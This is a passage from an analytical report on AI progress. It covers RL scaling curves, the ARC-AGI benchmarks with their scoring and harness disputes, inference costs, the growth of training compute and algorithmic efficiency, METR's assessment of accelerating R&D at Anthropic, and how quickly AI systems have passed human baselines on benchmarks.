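This curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute grows up to the midpoint and then shrinks, whereas under a power law it shrinks from the start. The power law that Khatri and colleagues tried has a ceiling, unlike Kaplan's, and is almost identical to the S-curve far above the midpoint, but the two give different predictions from early results. For the longest run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run leveled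 off near 65%.

The straight trends for o1 are consistent with this result. The middle of an S-curve looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, and OpenAI may have measured only that part.

The ceiling is also specific to one model and one training method. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason at greater length also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Other changes that researchers had thought important mostly made training faster and barely changed the ceiling. A developer whose RL gains are fading can therefore often raise the ceiling by changing the model or the training method.

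This is good evidence that developers can forecast an RL run from its early stages. However, the forecasts extended only two to three times beyond the fitted range and covered held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose along with scores on the held-out problems, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well such gains carry over to different kinds of task.

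### The puzzles that larger models could not solve

ARC-AGI shows the effect of inference compute most clearly, because earlier scaling had barely raised scores on it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells by 30. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

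GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes. Over the same four years, language models went from failing to passing many other tests.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, attributes this to the benchmark's design. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and there are too few examples for statistical pattern-matching. The paper argues that a language model without extra work at test time can only recall and blend patterns from its training data. Puzzle scores are limited evidence for such a strong claim, which comes from the benchmark's own designers. But the other successful method of 2024, test-time training, gives this claim some support. In this method, software briefly adjusts a network's parameters to each new puzzle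 before the network answers. Teams using it reached 53.5% on the private puzzles that year.

Reasoning alone did not immediately produce a jump in scores on ARC Prize's benchmark. In September 2024, the organization reported only modest scores for o1 and asked why they were so far below the model's results in mathematics and programming.

### o3-preview, December 2024

Three months later, OpenAI let ARC Prize test an early version of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that it scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, which the foundation keeps unpublished but sends to companies' models. With about 172 times as much compute, o3 scored 87.5%. Chollet called the result a "step-function increase" and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI.

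Both scores were below the human baselines of 97% and 98%. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The Decoder reported that the o3 OpenAI released in 2025 did much worse, scoring 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting. The December result was achieved at great expense and was a poor guide to the product that customers would get.

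With 172 times as much compute, o3-preview failed 12.5% of the puzzles instead of 24.3%, an improvement of about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

The price in dollars is much less certain. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reported an initial cost of $6,677 for the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The more expensive setting used 172 times the compute, which implies roughly $2,900 per puzzle and $1.1 million for the set. By March 2025, Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gave about $200 per puzzle for the cheaper setting, an estimate based on the prices of another OpenAI model. ARC Prize has since changed its figures again, and after this test it began to require costs alongside scores.

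### ARC-AGI-2, from near zero to 91%

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. The format is the same, but a puzzle may combine several rules, apply them in sequence or use shapes as symbols. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as in the first version, and their pooled score is 100%.

The reasoning models of the day solved almost none of the new puzzles. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini scored 0%, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.3%, and the released o3 scored below 3%. In that year's ARC Prize competition, the best team scored 24% using a 4-billion-parameter model, computer-generated practice puzzles and test-time training.

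*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score then rose to 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with Fields Model, an Austrian non-profit project, and four teams passed the 85% threshold the organisers had set for the grand prize. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figures and adds that the system ran on open-source AI without internet access.

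Size mattered little for some of these systems. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, only slightly larger than AlexNet, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. GPT-3, more than 2,000 times larger, scored 0% on the easier first version of ARC. But GPT-3 was a general language model, while competition entrants can design their systems for one kind of puzzle, so their scores are evidence about methods for solving ARC puzzles and only weak evidence about general reasoning.

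### ARC-AGI-3 and its squared score

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo an action or click. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

About 500 members of the public tried the games, with ten people assigned to each. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level the first time they saw the game. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and, as in ARC-AGI-2, combines results from different people.

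The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The level score is

(human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for that level. Unsquared, it would get 50%, which the designers thought too generous to wasteful play. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. Here is an invented game:

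| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted total is 1 + 1.28 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.03 out of 15, so the model scores 27% despite completing four of the five levels. Without the squaring it would score 41%. A model that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus on a level, but no game can score above 100%.

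Both models and people can therefore complete much of a game and still get a low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but an average well below 100% is to be expected, because about half of the people who finish a level need more actions than the median, and those who give up get nothing for the levels they don't finish.

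*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this rule counts only moves in the game, however long a model reasons between them. The scoring thus favours systems that replace trial and error with inference compute.

### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch was 0.5%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on the same semi-private games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

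The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A reasoning model does most of its reasoning in hidden text before it writes a visible reply. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes in the model's visible replies, so the hidden reasoning is lost after every move. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and uses OpenAI's compaction method to compress the record when it grows too long.

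OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that Sol was working out each game from scratch on every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT.

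ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust harnesses, which can contain their builders' understanding of particular games. In early tests, researchers built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which adds general memory features. ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it is the same for every model, and believes a truly general AI should succeed with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

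The adapter seems fairer for comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking from one move to the next and would also play badly if they forgot it. With the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Leaving aside whether developers had trained for this format, Astra clearly passed the human baseline six months after the benchmark's release.

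A comparison between models has to use the same harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
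| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December scores are from Faisal's account. With adapters, the leading models now score so close to the maximum that the test hardly separates them, though it still does with the Standard harness. ARC Prize never treated a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, and it notes that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

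### What an answer costs

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that charts like OpenAI's make this kind of scaling look better than it is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points to the logarithmic axis, on which a steady rise in accuracy means an exponential rise in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, going from 40% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much. The o3-preview result showed a gain of only about 5 points for each tenfold increase.

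Training also has diminishing returns. Under Kaplan's law, each 11% reduction in loss takes ten times the compute, and developers still found it worth the money. But a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, while it pays for inference on every question. A reader commenting on *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that a company can survive spending a hundred million dollars on training, but not on each answer.

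A stronger reply is that Ord's argument describes one model at one moment, and the whole curve moves as models improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that reaching a fixed level of benchmark performance keeps getting cheaper, while running the newest models through the tests gets more expensive. OpenAI's figures for late 2026 fit the finding that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, claimed that the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

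ARC Prize's own testing bills have risen. The cheaper o3-preview run cost an estimated $6,677 in 2024, while GPT-6 Astra's runs in 2026 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, though the tasks were longer. To save money, the foundation now stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. This hardly affects scores, since a level finished at that point would earn only 4%.

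More reasoning can lower the cost of a task. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. This is probably because better play takes fewer moves, and the company running the model charges for every move. In the adapter, the effort setting barely changed the score. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", so a good memory helped more than extra reasoning on these games.

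People are still far cheaper at this task. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they finished.

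## What chips, spending and better methods each contributed, 2012 to 2026

A developer who wants more training compute can use faster chips, buy more of them, train for longer or keep the chips busier. The total is the product of all four:

training compute = peak speed of one chip × number of chips × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could do if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves, usually well under half. Better methods produce a better model from the same number of operations.

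### From two chips to 16,384

Comparing AlexNet, from 2012, with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, shows how much each factor grew. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Meta reported that training its model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about 31 million chip-hours on up to 16,384 chips, which is 78 days if all the chips ran throughout. Utilisation in the table is the total divided by the other three factors.

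| Factor | AlexNet | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak speed of one chip, per second | 1.58 × 10¹² | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 626 | 1.71 times |
| Number of chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 2.12 times |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 78 days | 14 | 1.25 times |
| Utilisation | 33% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.00 times |
| Training compute | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 76 million | 4.5 times |

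On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up instead of multiplying, half of the growth came from using more chips, 35% from faster chips and 15% from longer training. Neither faster chips nor more spending would have been enough alone. Meta's run would have taken about 134 years on 16,384 of AlexNet's chips and more than 1,700 years on two of Meta's chips.

Utilisation hardly changed, even though 16,384 chips are much harder to keep busy than two. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours, most of them due to faulty hardware.

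### What made the chips faster

Graphics chips suit neural networks because nearly all the work is multiplying and adding, and most of the calculations don't depend on each other. A graphics chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do them at the same time. These are the published specifications of some of Nvidia's chips, with speeds from 2017 on given for 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year | Peak operations per second | Memory | Memory read per second |
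| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTX 580 (AlexNet) | 2010 | 1.6 trillion | 3 GB | 0.19 TB |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 trillion | 16 GB | 0.9 TB |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | 40 GB | 1.6 TB |
| H100 (Llama 3.1) | 2022 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 trillion | 192 GB | 8 TB |

The GTX 580 stored each number in 32 bits. An H100 doing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic performs 67 trillion operations per second, 42 times as many as the GTX 580. The remaining factor of 15 comes from two changes that help neural networks but do little for most other software.

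With the V100, Nvidia introduced the tensor core, a unit that multiplies two small grids of numbers in a single step. The chip then spends less time and energy fetching instructions and moving numbers around. Lower-precision numbers also help. The area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so a chip can fit many more 16-bit multipliers than 32-bit ones. Shorter numbers take up less memory as well.

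Using fewer bits increases rounding error. Training makes many tiny changes to the parameters, and a 16-bit number can be too coarse to register them. *Mixed Precision Training* (Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues, 2017) describes a remedy that became standard. The software does the multiplications in 16 bits but keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter and adds the changes to that copy. It also multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass, so that small corrections don't round to zero, and divides the constant out afterwards. Newer chips also handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and developers have begun to train with them. Few bits are left to remove, though, so this source of speed can't last much longer.

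Memory speed improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. The H100 does arithmetic 626 times as fast as the GTX 580 but reads its memory only 17 times as fast. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token in the forward pass. In the time an H100 takes to read one parameter, it could apply that parameter to about 295 tokens. Training software therefore processes many tokens together. A chip generating a single answer one token at a time spends most of its time waiting for memory.

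The links between chips matter because large models don't fit on one chip. Training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the parameters, their 32-bit copies, the corrections and some running averages. For 405 billion parameters, that comes to 6.5 terabytes, the memory of 81 H100s. Meta split each layer across eight chips in one server and divided the layers among sixteen groups of chips, so one copy of the model took up 128 chips. It ran 128 copies on different text and combined their corrections after every step. This works only if the links are fast enough that the chips don't wait for each other.

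Part of the gain from a better chip can come from buying more silicon. The B200, for example, is two large pieces of silicon in one package. It does 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so each piece is only about 14% faster than an H100.

### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) was the first widely known measurement of growth in training compute. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a more than tenfold increase every year. The compute used in a single run rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo.

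This pace did not last. By that measure AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3 used only twice as much two and a half years later. At the earlier pace, GPT-3 would have used several hundred times as much. In the early years a laboratory could make a one-time jump from a few chips to hundreds at a cost that was small for a large company. AlphaGo Zero was also an outlier, so a trend line drawn through it is too steep.

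Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (2024) covers many more models and a longer period, from 2010 to 2024. The growth of 4.5 times a year between AlexNet and Llama 3.1 is in the middle of the range it found.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 500 AI clusters built between 2019 and 2025. They found that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year. The largest cluster they knew of in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, used hardware that cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power.

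Splitting performance growth equally between more chips and faster chips understates the role of spending, because the faster chips also cost more. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. If performance grew by a factor of 2.5, each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the growth came from higher spending and 30% from more performance per dollar.

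Training compute also grew faster than the clusters. Developers must have made up the difference by training for longer and giving single runs a larger share of their chips, and both have limits. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* (2022) estimates that runs longer than about 15 months make little sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Once both limits are reached, training compute can grow only as fast as the clusters, unless utilisation improves.

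### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much the compute needed to reach it falls each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as the target. In 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, which is a reduction by a factor of 1.7 a year.

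Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to the losses of more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, with an extra term that makes each unit of compute and data count for more in later years. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Even at the central estimate, increased compute contributed more than better methods to the fall in loss over those years.

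Other estimates are higher, mostly because they count improvements that loss on ordinary text misses, including much of what post-training does. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as giving a model tools or better prompts. It finds that most of them raised a benchmark score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Ho and colleagues also got higher rates than the earlier work on loss when they estimated efficiency from the benchmark scores behind the ECI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a rate of about 4 times a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

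The largest figures measure the price of using a model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. This price also falls when companies train small models for longer, run them on newer chips or cut their profit margins, so it is a poor measure of training efficiency.

### Methods that only pay off at scale

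All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed the main innovations of the period from small modern models, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed. These innovations made the models less than 10 times more efficient. Others described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10, for a combined gain of less than 100 times, which left more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

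Researchers found most of the compute saving from better methods when they trained models of different sizes. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design most language models used before it, and found that the Transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute grows, so the saving gets larger with scale.

As an invented example, suppose that the old design's loss above an ideal floor falls with compute C as C^−0.04, the new design's falls as C^−0.05, and the two are equally good at 10¹⁶ FLOP. To match the new design at 10²⁰ FLOP, the old one would need 10 times as much compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need 100 times as much. A researcher with a small budget would therefore measure a tenfold gain from the same method that gave a large company a hundredfold gain.

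The Chinchilla correction also saves more on a large run than on a small one, because Kaplan's rule makes models more oversized as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models of 2023 and could account for a total gain of about 6,900 times, 91% of it from the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction.

This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, since nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of GPT-4. But the small-scale result is solid enough to cast doubt on any clean split of the gains between compute and methods. Most of the gain from better methods would not have appeared at 2012 levels of compute, and much of the extra compute would have been wasted without those methods. The result also implies that efficiency for small models has improved far more slowly than is usually estimated.

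### GPT-5 and the return of pretraining

OpenAI probably used less total compute to train GPT-5, its new flagship model in 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier. This estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5 (But GPT-6 Probably Won't)* (2025), as OpenAI has not published either figure. Each earlier numbered version of GPT had used far more compute than the one before.

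Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning producing more improvement for the same money, though some people took it as a sign that scaling had stopped working. Reinforcement learning was still a small part of the budget, so a developer could increase spending on it several times over for a medium-sized model and gain more, and sooner, than by training a larger one. Epoch AI expected this advantage to last only while spending on reinforcement learning remained small compared with spending on the main training run.

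Figures from 2026 suggest that the main training run, or pretraining, is far from exhausted. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss before post-training, on held-out text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

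A chart of loss against release date can't show how much of the improvement came from more compute, better data or better methods. The faster period lasted less than a year, and code from one company is a narrow sample. A newer model might do better on that code partly because its training data contain more similar code. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had stopped improving models.

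### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on what drives progress inside a developer comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. They saw training compute figures, efficiency data and scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

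METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about the index itself.

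Anthropic's index combines public benchmarks with the company's own, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, as *over eight months of progress in two* points out. The result also depends on models that outsiders could not test. Anthropic reported a 1.7-times speed-up when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

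METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Compute can still contribute to the pace of progress without having caused it to increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a simple way to think about this, treating a model's capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

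If compute and efficiency each grow fourfold a year, their product grows 16-fold. Scores on an index like the ECI rise roughly with the logarithm of this product, so for progress to be twice as fast, the product has to grow 16 × 16 = 256-fold a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 64-fold, which is 4³, or three times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. All of the acceleration then comes from efficiency, though progress would still slow by a quarter if compute stopped growing.

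By this calculation, METR's finding would require researchers to find improvements about three times as fast, with experiments that also need compute. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so the labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or about ninefold. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates very roughly tenfold.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model sped them up about 12 times. Cotra finds the match with her own figure surprisingly good. It is weak support for her figure, which could easily be half or double, and METR itself gave the polls very little weight. People answered them quickly, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

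### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's researchers think most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae gives their estimate as about 80%, with high uncertainty. AI mainly helps human researchers and does not yet work on its own. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

One obvious candidate is compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has every reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. He uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

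labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both inputs triple, progress triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% to the labour that AI adds. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below half.

Tadepalli's result is a good correction to the idea that AI labour alone produced most of Anthropic's speedup, but the exact share depends on how credit is assigned. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still the reason the company sped up. The distinction matters most to people who want to slow AI development, because chips are easier to restrict than ideas. Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules on research compute.

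The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano make a broader version of this argument. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that they find faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because a company can spend much more on staff, data and experiments while its training runs grow no faster than before.

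Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration was the company catching up with the leaders. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the public ECI in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Each company's pace therefore roughly doubled once, which does not mean that the industry's best score sped up twice. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would have reached Anthropic a year later.

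This explains the timing well, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part at the start. It fits less well with METR's conclusion about October 2026, which relies partly on evidence that outsiders haven't seen. The public scores alone aren't enough to decide between the two, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted once it had begun.

METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But METR also sees signs that some growth rates have risen further lately, and that the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects. METR saw no bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but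 its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team members did not fully agree with one another either. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing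 parts include the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, which anyone would need to choose between METR's explanation and those of its critics.

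## How often and how fast human baselines are passed, 2020 to 2026

The claim that AI systems now routinely pass human baselines means both that they pass many each year and that the time between a benchmark's release and a system passing its human baseline is getting shorter. Either could be true without the other. If researchers published twice as many benchmarks and AI systems took as long as ever to pass the human baseline on each one, systems would pass twice as many baselines but would not be passing them any faster after release.

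### Nine benchmarks from release to crossing

The table lists nine well-known benchmarks in order of release. A benchmark with two human baselines has two rows.

| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | Who set the baseline | First crossing | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 2010 | 5.1% | one practised annotator | February 2015 | nearly 60 |
| SQuAD, exact match | June 2016 | 82.3% | crowd workers | January 2018 | 19 |
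| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | crowd workers, by majority vote | June 2019 | 14 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | crowd workers, mostly by majority vote | January 2021 | 20 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 34.5% | crowd workers | September 2020 | 0 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% | the makers' estimate for experts | December 2023 | 39 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 69.7% | experts recruited by OpenAI | September 2024 | 10 |
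| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 81.2% | the makers' own experts | December 2024 | 13 |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 72.4% | computer science students | about March 2026, unconfirmed | about 23 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | none | – | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 62% | average attempt by 407 people | by February 2026 | at most 11 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 100% | the same people, pooled | not yet | 21 so far |

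Several of these dates are uncertain. For MMLU, the date when models passed the expert estimate of 89.8% depends on how many attempts a model gets at each question. Google's December 2023 technical report reports a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra. The model wrote 32 worked solutions to each question, and software chose the most common answer if enough of them agreed. With five solved examples and a direct answer, which was then the usual method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Models did not pass 90% with a single attempt per question until 2024. The expert estimate is itself partly guesswork, so a lead of 0.2 points over it is not meaningful.

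GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not help much. Its Diamond subset consists of questions on which the experts had agreed, which raises the experts' score. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses the higher of the two human baselines and lists OpenAI's o3 as the first model to pass it, with 87.7%. The choice of baseline changes the date of the crossing by only three months. By the end of 2025, the best model scored 93%.

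OSWorld tests whether a system can use a computer, with 369 tasks such as moving files, filling in web pages and combining several programs. The students who set the human baseline solved about 72% of the tasks and took about two minutes on a typical one. Stanford HAI puts the best AI system at 66.3%, up from about 12% when the benchmark was new, so it counts the baseline as not yet passed. That assessment was already going out of date when the report appeared. Arahi AI, a company that sells AI agents, mentions a reported score of 75.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and notes that no independent evaluation had confirmed it.

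A vendor's blog is weak evidence, and GPT-5.4 was tested on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, while the students had worked on the original tasks. With 369 tasks, each score also has a standard error of more than 2 points, so luck alone could explain the 2.6-point lead. AI systems had probably caught up with the students by spring 2026, but the score doesn't show that they were better.

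### GPT-4's exams, March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the largest group of human baselines passed at once. It lists GPT-4's results on more than 30 exams and exam sections, from school subjects to law and wine. OpenAI estimated how GPT-4 would rank among human candidates on 26 of them, and the estimate was clearly above the median on about 20.

The model did best on tests of knowledge and reading. It reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and the 93rd on the reading and writing part of the SAT, which American school students take. It was below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and between the 8th and 22nd in a school exam on English literature. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest, it scored 30 points out of 150, which is less than the 37.5 given for a blank paper, because an unanswered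 question earns more than a wrong answer.

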